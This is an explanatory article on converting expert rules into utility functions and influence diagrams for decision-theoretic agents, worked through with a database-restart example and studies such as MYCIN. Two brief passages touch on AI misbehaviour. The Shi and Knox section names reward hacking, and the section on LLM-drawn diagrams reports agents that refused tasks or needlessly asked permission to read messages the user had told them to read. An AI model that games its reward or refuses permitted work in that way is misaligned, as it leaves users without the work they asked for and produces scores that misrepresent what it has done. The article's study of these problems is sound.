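# Turning Expert Rules into Utility Functions for Decision-Theoretic Agents, and How the Result Can Go Wrong

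## What is a decision-theoretic agent, and what does its utility function do?

A decision-theoretic agent is a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility. It needs probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is to follow from each action, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a utility that measures how good it would be. The agent might be a program that advises doctors, the controller of a car, or software that looks after a server overnight. Changing its utility function can change what it does, even if its probabilities stay the same.

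People have to supply the utility function, and they often turn to experts for it. Experts tend to think in heuristics, informal rules about what to do, such as "never restart the database in working hours". Somebody then has to turn these rules into numbers. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010), in *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, consider building the utility part of a decision model at least as hard as building the probability part.

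### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is a weighted average. Each possible outcome contributes its utility, multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is about to go on a long walk and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella (utility 10), then to stay dry while carrying one (5), and would least like to get wet (0).

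| Action | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so a decision-theoretic agent takes it. If the chance of rain were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agent would leave the umbrella, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 6 and taking it would still have 5. Changing the utilities can also reverse the choice, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. If the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2, then at the original 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4. The agent therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes to make its choice.

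Utility is different from money. The encyclopedia gives Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, although the odds and the sums are the same for both. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, including preferences between uncertain prospects as well as between certain outcomes. Those preferences need not be selfish. When a designer builds an agent to act for somebody else, the utility function is supposed to record that person's preferences.

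The probabilities can come from data or from judgment. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 review that covers much of the history below, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz treat a probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. On this view, an expert can give a probability for an event without past data on it, and revise it when data arrive.

Expected utility theory describes how an agent ought to choose. People often choose otherwise, and some philosophers doubt that the theory covers every rational preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

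### Influence diagrams

A table is enough for two actions and three outcomes, but real problems have dozens of uncertain events and several decisions in a row. Designers usually lay these out in an influence diagram, also called a decision network. Matheson (2005) dates its invention to the mid-1970s, when it replaced awkward decision-tree work. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents it as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

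An influence diagram is a graph with arrows and no loops. It has three main kinds of node:

- Decision nodes, which analysts draw as rectangles, list the options open to the agent.
- Chance nodes, drawn as ovals, stand for events that the agent does not control. Each one holds a table of probabilities.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, give a number to each combination of their parent variables, the variables whose arrows point into them. Many authors call them value nodes.

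The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node shows that the event's probabilities depend on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a utility node shows that the variable counts towards the utility. An arrow into a decision node shows that the agent will know the variable's value when it chooses. If no arrows connect a variable to the utility node, directly or through other nodes, the agent has no reason to care about that variable.

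Henrion and colleagues illustrate this with a heart patient. The diagram has two decisions, whether to perform an angiogram (a test that produces images of the arteries) and whether to operate. Coronary artery disease is a chance node, because nobody can observe it directly, and it affects chest pain, the test result and the risk of a heart attack. Arrows run from chest pain and the test result into the surgery decision, because the doctor and patient will know both by then. Arrows also run into the utility node from length of life, quality of life and cost. These are the attributes, the measured aspects of an outcome that the utility function takes into account. The utility node has to represent how this patient would trade them against each other and how much risk the patient is willing to take.

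A designer can fill in such a diagram in stages. The first is to draw the graph, which shows what depends on what. The second is to specify the general forms of the relationships, for instance that more disease means more pain. The last is to enter the numbers, such as a probability of 0.25 that a patient with one diseased vessel has mild chest discomfort. The utility node needs numbers too. Without them, the agent has nothing to maximise, even if the diagram looks complete.

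A diagram may also have several utility nodes, in which case Bielza and colleagues define the total utility as the sum of their values. One node might depend only on the cost of a test and another on the patient's health. The agent adds the two values for every possible course of events. Adding is convenient because each node needs only a small table, but it also builds in an assumption about how the parts combine.

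Solving the diagram produces a policy for each decision node, which gives one option for every combination of things the agent might know at that point. Suppose that chest pain has three levels and that the angiogram can be clear, abnormal or not done. The policy for the surgery decision then has nine rows, each containing "operate" or "do not operate". One way to find the policy is to start with the last decision. For each of the nine rows, the solver calculates the expected utility of operating and of not operating, and keeps the better option. It then moves back to the decision about the test, which it can now evaluate because the surgery choice after each result is settled. Practical algorithms use the missing arrows to avoid listing every combination. Bielza and colleagues cite IctNeo, a large influence diagram for managing jaundice in newborns at a public hospital in Madrid, as an example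 of the difficulties that arise at full scale.

### Reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial and error, use the term "reward function" for a utility function evaluated step by step. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the two vocabularies correspond.

A trajectory is one complete course of events, from the agent's start to its end: the first situation, the first action, the situation that results, and so on. At each step the reward function takes the current situation, the action and the next situation, and returns a number. The sum of these numbers along the trajectory is the return. In symbols, with s for situations and a for actions:

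G(trajectory) = sum over steps t of R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The return G is what utility theorists call utility, and a policy's average return is its expected utility. (The formula here leaves out discounting, which some reward functions use to make later steps count for less.) Suppose a designer gives a self-driving car 100 points for arriving and takes away one point for each minute on the road. A 20-minute trip that arrives has a return of 80, and a 35-minute one has a return of 65. The designer may have thought only about single minutes and arrivals, but has in effect assigned a utility to every trip the car could make, including trips nobody pictured.

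Driving also shows how much a utility function may have to cover. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car. The utility function has to combine all of these into a single number. Engineers in motion planning and control usually reverse the sign and call the number a cost to minimise, but the problem of choosing it is the same.

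### From expert rules to utilities

The first computer programs for medical diagnosis, in the 1960s, used probabilities explicitly. Some did very well. Henrion and colleagues cite a system for acute abdominal pain that averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses, compared with 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians. But these programs typically assumed that a patient has only one disease and that symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known. Without these assumptions, the number of probabilities became unmanageable. Critics also found the method unlike the way doctors reason, and many users found the programs awkward. Interest faded in the early 1970s.

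Expert systems built from if-then rules took their place. The best known was MYCIN, a program that helped physicians diagnose and treat bacterial infections. Its developers turned specialists' advice into hundreds of rules, many with a "certainty factor", a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. One rule was, in effect, not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, traced the reasoning behind it: the drug settles in growing bones, it permanently blackens the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. It could apply the rule, but it had no record of how bad blackened teeth are, so it could not weigh them against an infection. Clancey also found that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed probability with judgments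 of harm and benefit. A high number could mean that a disease was likely or that missing it would be dangerous.

During the 1980s, researchers began to rebuild expert systems on decision analysis, the practice of applying decision theory to real choices. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion argued for this approach in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). By then, influence diagrams had made the crudest of the old assumptions unnecessary. The change was gradual. In 1991, Henrion and colleagues still described scepticism about decision theory as widespread in AI, and Haddawy's *Introduction to This Special Issue* (1999) reported a surge of interest in the preceding five years.

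Two early experiments compared rule-based systems with influence diagrams. In one, *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering*, Henrion and Cooley (1987) built one of each to diagnose and treat root disorders in apple trees. The rule-based system recommended fungicide whenever the evidence pointed to a fungal infection. The influence diagram also included the price of the treatment, the damage to the tree and the value of a healthy tree to the orchardist. It took somewhat more work to build but covered a wider range of cases. In one case it rated the fungicide as barely worth buying, which contradicted the expert's intuition. After the analyst and the expert went through the discrepancy, the expert changed his mind.

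Kalagnanam and Henrion's *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* compares the rules expert mechanics use to decide which part of a motorcycle engine to test next with the order that minimises expected time. Testing in the calculated order found faults 14 percent faster on average. (The 1991 review gives about 20 percent, from a later version of the study.) This was an easy case for decision analysis because everyone could agree that the goal was to minimise time, so it provides little evidence about problems where the objective is in doubt.

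Henrion and colleagues write that the preference model in rule-based systems is "only implicit or absent". An expected-utility calculation needs an explicit one, because its inputs are probabilities and utilities, and an instruction such as "treat suspected infections with fungicide" is neither. A designer who wants to keep the expert's knowledge must work out what the rule was meant to protect and how much that was worth.

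### A running example, and who is who

The following example is invented for illustration. A company runs an online service on a database that has started to fail. A software agent looks after it. The agent has three options: it may restart the database, leave it running in a degraded state, or call an engineer. The possible outcomes are full service, degraded service and data loss. The agent does not know for certain which outcome will follow from which action, but it has probabilities for them, and it knows the time of day. A person with long experience of such databases has given three rules:

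- "Restart a failing database."
- "Never restart in working hours."
- "Data loss is the worst thing that can happen."

Three parties influence what the agent does. The expert knows the work and, in this case, gave the rules. The designer writes the utility function. The operator is the person or body whose goals the agent is meant to serve, here the company. One person can fill more than one of these roles, but often different people fill them. In the apple study, the knowledge of root disease came from an expert, while the costs and preferences in the utility node were the orchardist's.

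A utility function should represent the operator's intended preferences, meaning the choices the operator would make between outcomes and risks after careful thought. A misspecification is a difference between the written utility function and those preferences that can change what the agent does. Doubling every utility in the umbrella example changes none of the agent's choices, so it is not a misspecification. But if the walker's real preferences fit the values 8, 4 and 2, and the designer has written 10, 5 and 0, the agent will sometimes bring the umbrella when the walker would rather leave it at home. A better solver does not fix this, because it still finds the best policy for the utilities the designer wrote.

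Wrong probabilities can lead to the same unwanted action, but they are a separate fault from a wrong utility function. Suppose the agent restarts the database when the company would have accepted a degraded service to avoid the risk of data loss. If the agent underestimated that risk, its beliefs need correcting, but if its estimate was right, the error is in the utility function.

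## How is an expert's rule turned into utility nodes?

To turn the database expert's three rules into utility nodes, a designer must find out what each rule protects, choose a way to measure it, and test whether the measures depend on each other before drawing the diagram. Most of this procedure comes from multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with outcomes that matter in several ways. The main example below is the rule "never restart in working hours".

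### Collecting the rules

The designer first writes down each rule, the situations the expert had in mind and any exceptions. The order of the rules can also carry information. In *Representing CARE Rules in a Decision-theoretic Formalism* (1996), Wagner, Overhage and colleagues studied 21 rules, containing 184 reminders, from a hospital record system that sends reminders to doctors. A typical rule lists several cases, and the program sends only the reminder for the first case that fits the patient. In a rule about uncontrolled high blood pressure, all the reminders to raise the dose of ACE inhibitors, one type of drug, came before those about calcium-channel blockers, and beta-blockers came last. The rule's author preferred the drugs in that order, but recorded the preference only in the order of the lines.

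Wagner and colleagues translate such a rule in four steps:

1. Create one decision node.
2. Add the option of sending nothing, with a utility of zero.
3. For each reminder, add an option, a chance node for what follows, and a utility function.
4. Check that the utilities agree with the preferences implied by the order of the cases.

Each reminder has four possible outcomes, since it may or may not be appropriate and the doctor may or may not follow it. The utility of an outcome is the value of the resulting treatment minus a penalty for interrupting the doctor. Wagner and colleagues had not run the translated rules or obtained utilities for them when they published. Their study is evidence that rules of this type fit into a decision model, but they did not test whether the model sends better reminders.

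The order of rules does not always express a preference. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in an arbitrary order, as Clancey explains in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). However, the order of the conditions inside a rule could matter a great deal, and some rules existed only to control when others ran. Before inferring preferences from a list of rules, a designer should ask the expert how the list came about.

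### Asking why a rule matters

An expert might say that the agent should never restart the database in working hours. When asked why, the expert answers that a restart cuts off everyone who is using it. When asked why that matters, the expert explains that people lose unsaved work and cannot continue until the database is back. If asked why that matters, the expert may simply say that the company wants its staff to be able to work.

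The decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls this a fundamental objective, meaning something people want for its own sake in the decision at hand. Avoiding restarts is only a means to it. Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* advises decision makers to start from what they value before looking at the available options. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, adapt this advice for people who write reward functions. They list every objective of a task, ask why each one is important, and then ask the same of each answer. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to minimising time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" lead to minimising cost.

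The designer should stop asking why at an objective that the agent's choices clearly influence. The company wants its staff to work so that it can earn money, and it wants money for further reasons. An objective as broad as "the company does well" is of little use to an agent that looks after one database, because almost everything else the company does also affects how well it does. The operator has to confirm the chosen objective, since the expert knows what a restart does but may not know what the company wants.

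One rule can also protect two things. The expert might add that nobody backs up the day's changes until the evening, so a restart at noon puts more data at risk. This reason belongs with the third rule, about data loss. If the designer lowers the utility of a noon restart because of the missing backup and also lowers the utility of losing data, they count the same loss twice. Henrion and colleagues warn against overlapping attributes for this reason, and also against leaving out important ones. Bielza and colleagues recommend testing each objective by asking the expert whether leaving it out could change the best course of action.

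### Choosing something to measure

"Staff can work" needs an attribute with a scale. Interrupted user-minutes, the number of people who cannot work multiplied by how long the interruption lasts, is a better attribute than minutes of downtime. Downtime is easy to record, but ten minutes would count the same with two people connected as with two hundred. If the database is slow but still running, the designer can count the share of their time that people lose.

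A hurried designer might skip all this and penalize the act directly, for example by subtracting 100 points for any restart between 9:00 and 17:00 instead of 0.1 points for each interrupted user-minute. The two penalties are equal in the ordinary case the expert probably had in mind, where 200 people are connected and a restart takes five minutes, but they differ in other cases.

| Course of events | Penalty on the act | Penalty on interrupted work |
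|---|---|---|
| Restart at 11:00 on a normal weekday, 200 users | 100 | 100 |
| Restart at 11:00 on a public holiday, 2 users | 100 | 1 |
| Restart at 21:00 before a major deadline, 150 users | 0 | 75 |
| No restart; 200 users lose a quarter of their time from 11:00 to 17:00 | 0 | 1,800 |

With a penalty on the act, the agent avoids a harmless restart on a holiday and has no reason to avoid a disruptive one at night. The most serious case is the last row, where the agent incurs no penalty for leaving the database slow for six hours, even though this interrupts far more work than a restart would.

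Sometimes a penalty on the act is correct. The company may have promised customers in a contract not to restart the database during the day. If so, breaking that promise matters even if nobody notices. The designer can check by asking the expert and the operator whether a restart at 11:00 would still be bad if it interrupted no one. If they say yes, the rule serves another objective, which needs its own attribute.

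### Testing whether preferences depend on each other

Asking for the utility of every combination of attribute levels quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Five attributes with four levels each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Designers therefore try to build the utility function from smaller parts, and each way of doing so requires the operator's preferences to have a particular structure.

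The simplest form is additive. The designer rates the levels of each attribute from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, gives each attribute a weight, and adds:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the rating of attribute i and kᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. This form is valid only under additive independence, which means that the operator cares about the chances of each attribute's levels but not about which levels occur together. Suppose the company keeps two copies of its data. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both copies survive or both are lost. In another, exactly one copy survives and the coin decides which. Each copy has an even chance of surviving in either gamble, so an additive utility function with these two attributes gives both gambles the same expected utility. Most companies would strongly prefer the second, because one copy is enough to restore everything.

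A weaker condition is utility independence. Leonelli and Smith (2017), in *Directed Expected Utility Networks*, define it by rescaling the utility of an attribute so that its worst level is 0 and its best is 1 while the other attributes stay fixed:

u(x given z) = [U(x, z) − U(worst, z)] / [U(best, z) − U(worst, z)]

In this formula, x is the level of the attribute and z is the levels of the others. The attribute is utility independent of the others if the result is the same for every z. In practice, the designer asks about a gamble over one attribute, then changes the fixed levels of the others and asks again to see whether the answer changes. Bielza and colleagues reproduce a cancer patient's utility function that fails this test, with wealth and health each on a scale from 0 to 1. Health at the midpoint of its scale is worth 0.78 of full health when wealth is 0.1 but only 0.60 when wealth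 is 1, so the patient's willingness to gamble with health depends on wealth.

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is:

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

The weights no longer have to sum to 1. The constant K makes U equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. A negative K means the attributes can substitute for each other, as the two copies of the data do. A positive K means they are worth more together.

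Generalised additive utility handles more irregular preferences. The designer puts attributes into groups, which may overlap, gives each group a joint table, and adds the tables' values. The operator may care about combinations within a group, but not about how combinations from different groups are paired, beyond what the shared attributes already fix.

| Form | What the operator's preferences may depend on | Numbers for five attributes with four levels |
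|---|---|---|
| One joint table | Any combination of levels | 1,024 |
| Additive | The chances for each attribute separately | 20 ratings and 5 weights |
| Multiplicative | Combinations, but with the same attitude to gambles on any group of attributes whatever the levels of the rest | 20 ratings and 5 weights |
| Generalised additive, with groups {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5} | Combinations inside each group | 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40 |

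### What goes wrong when nodes simply add up

Bielza and colleagues advise designers to add or multiply utility nodes only after verifying the independence condition that each form requires. Adding is tempting because, according to Leonelli and Smith, almost all the fast methods for solving influence diagrams assume an additive utility function.

The two copies of the data show one way an additive function can fail when nobody checks that it fits. Suppose keeping both copies is worth 1 to the company, keeping one is worth 0.9, and losing both is worth 0. A multiplicative function with both weights at 0.9 and K at about −0.99 fits these values. An additive function with equal weights gives keeping one copy a value of 0.5. Suppose also that each machine has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, and the agent must decide where to store the copies.

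| Storage | Expected utility, company's values | Expected utility, additive function |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies on one machine | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Copies on separate machines | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The additive function gives the agent no reason to separate the copies. If a single machine is even slightly cheaper, the agent puts both on it.

In other cases the direction of a preference changes. The company normally wants the database to keep running. If a fault has damaged the records, however, staff who carry on working will build on false data, and an interruption is better. Let the four combinations have these values:

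| | Service running | Service interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Data intact | 100 | 80 |
| Data damaged | 0 | 30 |

A designer who asks about interruptions only when the data are intact will subtract 20 points for an interruption in every case. With that separate node, the agent always prefers to keep the service running, even if it is 90 percent sure that the data are damaged. At that probability, by the company's own values, keeping the service running has an expected utility of 10 and interrupting it has 35. The agent should interrupt the service whenever the chance of damage exceeds 40 percent. A multiplicative function does not solve this problem because it also requires the preference for a running service to hold whatever the state of the data, so the designer needs a joint table for the two attributes.

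Leonelli and Smith met the same difficulty in a project to help British local authorities judge policies on food poverty. An initial study assumed additive utilities to keep the analysis simple, but discussions with the people whose preferences the utilities were meant to represent showed that this assumption was "far from ideal". No existing method could solve the diagram without it, so Leonelli and Smith developed new algorithms, though a designer with less time might well have kept the additive assumption.

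### Drawing the nodes

For the database agent, the designer can now draw a decision node whose options are to restart the database, leave it running, or call an engineer. Chance nodes represent the fault, the number of people connected, the interrupted user-minutes and the state of the data. Arrows run from the decision and the number of people connected to the interrupted user-minutes, and from the decision and the fault to the state of the data. One utility node has the interrupted user-minutes and the state of the data as parents, because preferences over them interact. A second utility node covers the engineer's time, and the agent adds the two utilities.

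Neither the restart decision nor the time of day has an arrow directly into a utility node. The time of day matters only because it predicts how many people are connected. If the contract forbids daytime restarts, the designer adds a third utility node with the restart decision and the time of day as parents.

Wagner and colleagues' final check, whether the diagram reproduces the expert's rule in ordinary cases, applies here too. This example ignores the risk to the data and assumes that a restart after 17:00 interrupts nobody. At 11:00, with 200 people connected, a restart takes up 1,000 user-minutes. Waiting until 17:00 takes up more than that if the slow database wastes over 1.4 percent of people's time. The agent therefore follows the rule only when the fault is mild. The expert may have been thinking only of mild faults, or daytime restarts may do harm that the expert has not mentioned,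 in which case the diagram is incomplete. The designer has to ask the expert before trusting either the rule or the diagram.

### Goals with deadlines

The rule "Restart a failing database" is closer to a goal than to a prohibition, since the expert wants the service back, probably by a certain time. The obvious translation assigns a utility of 1 to full service by 9:00 and 0 to anything else. An agent with this utility function has no reason to restore service for most users if it cannot restore it for all of them, and no reason to keep trying after 9:00.

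Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, turn such goals into utilities by balancing how fully and when the agent achieves a goal against the resources it uses. For the database, a simple version could multiply the share of users who can work by a time factor, which is 1 until 9:00 and falls linearly to 0 at noon. Restoring service for 80 percent of users by 9:00 then scores 0.8, and restoring it for everyone at 10:00 scores 0.67. A separate term subtracts the cost of the engineer's time.

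The operator has to specify the shape of the time factor. If the company needs the database for a single event at 9:00, the factor should drop to 0 immediately after 9:00. Multiplying by the factor also assumes that a delay reduces the value of partial and full service by the same proportion.

### Working backwards from a rule

A designer can also start from a finished rule and calculate the assumptions behind it. The best-known example is MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

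Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986), in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, treated the rule as the answer to a decision problem. They modelled the choice explicitly and used a software tool to calculate and plot the merit of the rule's advice. The hidden trade-off is between curing the infection and staining the child's teeth. In a simplified version, a doctor should give tetracycline instead of another antibiotic only if:

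(extra chance of a cure) × (value of a cure) > (chance of stained teeth) × (harm of stained teeth)

Suppose a cure has a utility of 100, stained teeth have a utility of −10, and tetracycline has a 0.5 chance of staining the teeth. Tetracycline is then the better choice only if it raises the chance of a cure by more than 5 percentage points. The rule is therefore right when another drug works almost as well, but wrong when the child is allergic to that drug and the next best is 30 points less effective. Age matters because it affects the chance of staining, which is close to zero once the permanent teeth have formed. Clancey observed in 1982 that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification, and this calculation lets a program reason in that way too.

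This method is limited because a rule gives an inequality, not a number. The tetracycline rule implies that stained teeth outweigh the usual difference between the drugs, but not by how much. A rule with a threshold is more informative. Wagner and colleagues mention that developers of reminder systems have a rule of thumb against writing a reminder that is a false alarm more than 66 percent of the time. If a reminder at exactly that rate is just worth sending, the benefit of a correct reminder must be about twice the harm of a false alarm, since 0.34 × 2 is roughly 0.66. The developers may never have thought of that ratio, and they might reject it if they saw it.

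### A hospital's utility function

IctNeo, the Madrid diagram for managing jaundice in newborns, illustrates the work involved in a real case. Doctors and parents helped build its hierarchy of objectives, which has six attributes under the overall objective of well-being: economic cost, social cost, emotional cost, the risk of being admitted to hospital, injuries from treatment, and injuries from the jaundice itself. The designers could measure economic cost in money, but they had to construct a scale for social cost.

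Bielza and colleagues report that the utility function needs 5,400 numbers. Comparing every pair of outcomes would require people to make 14,577,300 judgments. A designer therefore has a strong practical reason to assume that the attributes are independent, whether or not they are. In the standard procedure that Bielza and colleagues describe, the designer first questions the experts about gambles and then uses their answers to choose the form of the function. Even then, the same person may give very different answers if the method of questioning changes.

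### Replacing an outcome with its causes

Shi and Knox have a different way of reducing the work. After deriving a set of measurable outcomes, they note that some are expensive to observe and some follow from others. Their second step lets causes stand in for their effects. The designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. The aim is to cover every outcome that matters at the lowest total cost. Shi and Knox prove that this is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, the cheapest set of variables that blocks every path from the root causes to those outcomes, and standard algorithms can find one quickly. (A final step fits weights to the selected variables.)

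Even after the designer has asked why a rule exists, the method can lead back to penalizing the act itself. Suppose the graph for the database has one arrow, from daytime restarts to interrupted work. Restarts are easy to log and interrupted user-minutes are hard to measure, so the cover that is easiest to measure is the restart alone. The designer then ends up penalizing restarts instead of the interruptions they cause.

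In one driving example, Shi and Knox point out that trip time and collisions influence each other. Because the graph cannot contain a loop, they keep the arrow from trip time to collisions and delete the reverse one. If the graph contained only these two variables, trip time would cover both, and the reward function would have no term for collisions. A fuller graph would include other causes of collisions, such as speed, and the designer would have to cover those too. The terms in the reward function therefore depend on how complete the graph is.

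Let y be an outcome with utility U(y), x its causes, and V(x) the average utility of y when the causes are x. Substituting V(x) for U(y) leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, provided that the agent affects y only through x and that the relationship between x and y does not change. The database example violates the first condition, because the agent can also interrupt work by leaving a slow database alone. The second condition fails if the company later installs a standby server that takes over during restarts. Restarts would then no longer interrupt anyone, but the agent would still be penalized for them. Shi and Knox also consider only linear reward functions, so V(x) has to be a weighted sum of the causes, which it often is not.

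Shi and Knox report no experiments that show how often these problems arise. They expect their framework to reduce reward hacking, where an agent scores highly in ways its designer did not want, because it rewards real objectives rather than intermediate behaviour. Substituting causes for outcomes weakens that protection. The substitution is often unnecessary in an influence diagram, because the agent can use a cause that is easy to observe to predict the outcome and still have a utility node that depends on the outcome.

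### Diagrams drawn by language models

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues had a language model draw an influence diagram of its task before acting. For an agent that runs code, the diagram might have a decision node for running or refusing a script, a chance node for whether the script is harmful, and two utility nodes, "helpfulness" and "safety". A function checks the diagram for loops, disconnected parts and other structural errors. The system then converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's prompt. The model can revise the diagram after each action.

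The method made agents more cautious. On RedCode-Exec, a test with 4,050 cases of risky code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47 percent of the cases with the method, 31 percent with only a safety prompt, and 18 percent with a basic prompt. Harmful code still achieved its effect in 42 percent of cases, down from 54 percent with the safety prompt. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, the method improved only slightly on existing safety prompts. These results are for models from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

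This also uses influence diagrams much more loosely than decision analysis does. The prompt contains the nodes' names and descriptions and the arrows between them, and the model reasons about them in words without calculating an expected utility. In tests on a simulated phone, some agents completed fewer harmless tasks than before, mainly because they asked for permission to read text messages even when the user's instruction required reading them. Naming the nodes "helpfulness" and "safety" does not specify how much privacy risk is acceptable for a completed task. The structural check does not determine this either, and it would accept a diagram in which the two nodes overlap or an important cause of harm is missing.

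## What does a ranking of outcomes leave undecided?

The database expert's third rule, "data loss is the worst thing that can happen", ranks outcomes. Since the company also prefers full service to degraded service, the designer has a complete order: full service, degraded service, data loss. This ordinal preference shows which outcomes are better, but not by how much. The ranking would be enough if the agent could pick an outcome directly, but it picks actions, and most of them can lead to more than one outcome.

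### One ranking, two choices

Suppose a restart restores full service with probability 0.9 and loses data with probability 0.1, while leaving the database running is certain to give degraded service. A designer who has only the ranking might assign a utility of 2 to full service, 1 to degraded service and 0 to data loss. Another might assign 100, 90 and −1,000, which have the same order.

| Utilities (full, degraded, data loss) | Restart | Leave running | Choice |
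|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 1 | Restart |
| 100, 90, −1,000 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10 | 90 | Leave running |

If p is the chance that a restart loses data, the agent restarts whenever:

p < [U(full) − U(degraded)] / [U(full) − U(data loss)]

The limit is 50 percent with the first set of utilities and about 0.9 percent (10/1,100) with the second. The expert's rule gives no reason to prefer either limit.

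A ranking does settle some risky choices. Suppose that calling an engineer gives full service with probability 0.95 and data loss with probability 0.05, and that the engineer's time costs nothing. Calling is then better than restarting under any utilities that respect the order, because it has a higher chance of full service and a lower chance of data loss. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, which means that one action is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of the ranking or better. Neither restarting nor leaving the database running dominates the other, because a restart is more likely to give full service but less likely to give at least degraded service.

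### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences an expected-utility calculation can represent. Their theorem is about preferences between gambles, where a sure outcome counts as a gamble with only one result. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
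- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is small enough.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of a third outcome, C, replaces part of each.

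If a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive linear rescaling, so a designer can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing any choice. Utilities of 50, 30 and 10 therefore produce the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. Utilities of 100, 90 and −1,000 can lead to different choices, because the step from degraded to full service is 1/110 of the whole range instead of half. Utilities are called cardinal when the relative sizes of their differences matter as well as their order.

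The theorem also shows how much information the ranking lacks. Rescaling the utilities does not change the agent's choices, so the designer can set full service to 1 and data loss to 0, leaving only the utility of degraded service to determine. That utility equals the probability of full service at which the company would be indifferent between degraded service for certain and a gamble between full service and data loss. The probability is 0.5 for the first set of utilities and about 0.991 for the second. A ranking of n outcomes with no ties leaves n − 2 such utilities undecided, and designers usually find them by asking experts about gambles.

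### Adding up ranks

Ranks can also mislead an agent that faces no risk, if outcomes differ in more than one attribute. Suppose the designer scores service as 3 for full, 2 for degraded and 1 for interrupted, and scores data as 2 if every record survives and 1 if the last hour's changes are lost. The agent can either restore full service and lose the last hour's changes, which scores 3 + 1 = 4, or keep every record and interrupt the service, which scores 1 + 2 = 3. It picks the higher total and loses the changes.

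If the designer scores the two levels of data as 1 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, the sums become 4 and 6, and the agent keeps the data, even though both scales put the levels in the same order. The number of levels matters too. If the designer splits "degraded" into "slightly slow" and "very slow", full service scores 4 instead of 3 and counts for more, although the company's preferences have not changed.

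### Strict priorities

An operator might try to avoid the problem by saying "safety always first". Taken literally, this means the agent compares the chances of data loss and considers the quality of service only if those chances are exactly equal. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

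Strict priorities can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity, so no single utility function can represent them. For example, if avoiding data loss takes strict priority over service quality, certain degraded service is better than full service with a one-in-a-billion chance of data loss, or with any smaller chance above zero.

Suppose the agent estimates the chance of data loss at 0.010000 percent if the database stays slow all day and at 0.010001 percent if it restarts. The agent will leave 200 people working on a slow database all day to avoid an extra risk of one in 100 million. Its estimates are almost certainly less accurate than that, so an estimation error may determine its choice. The quality of service affects the choice only when two actions have exactly the same estimated risk, which hardly ever happens.

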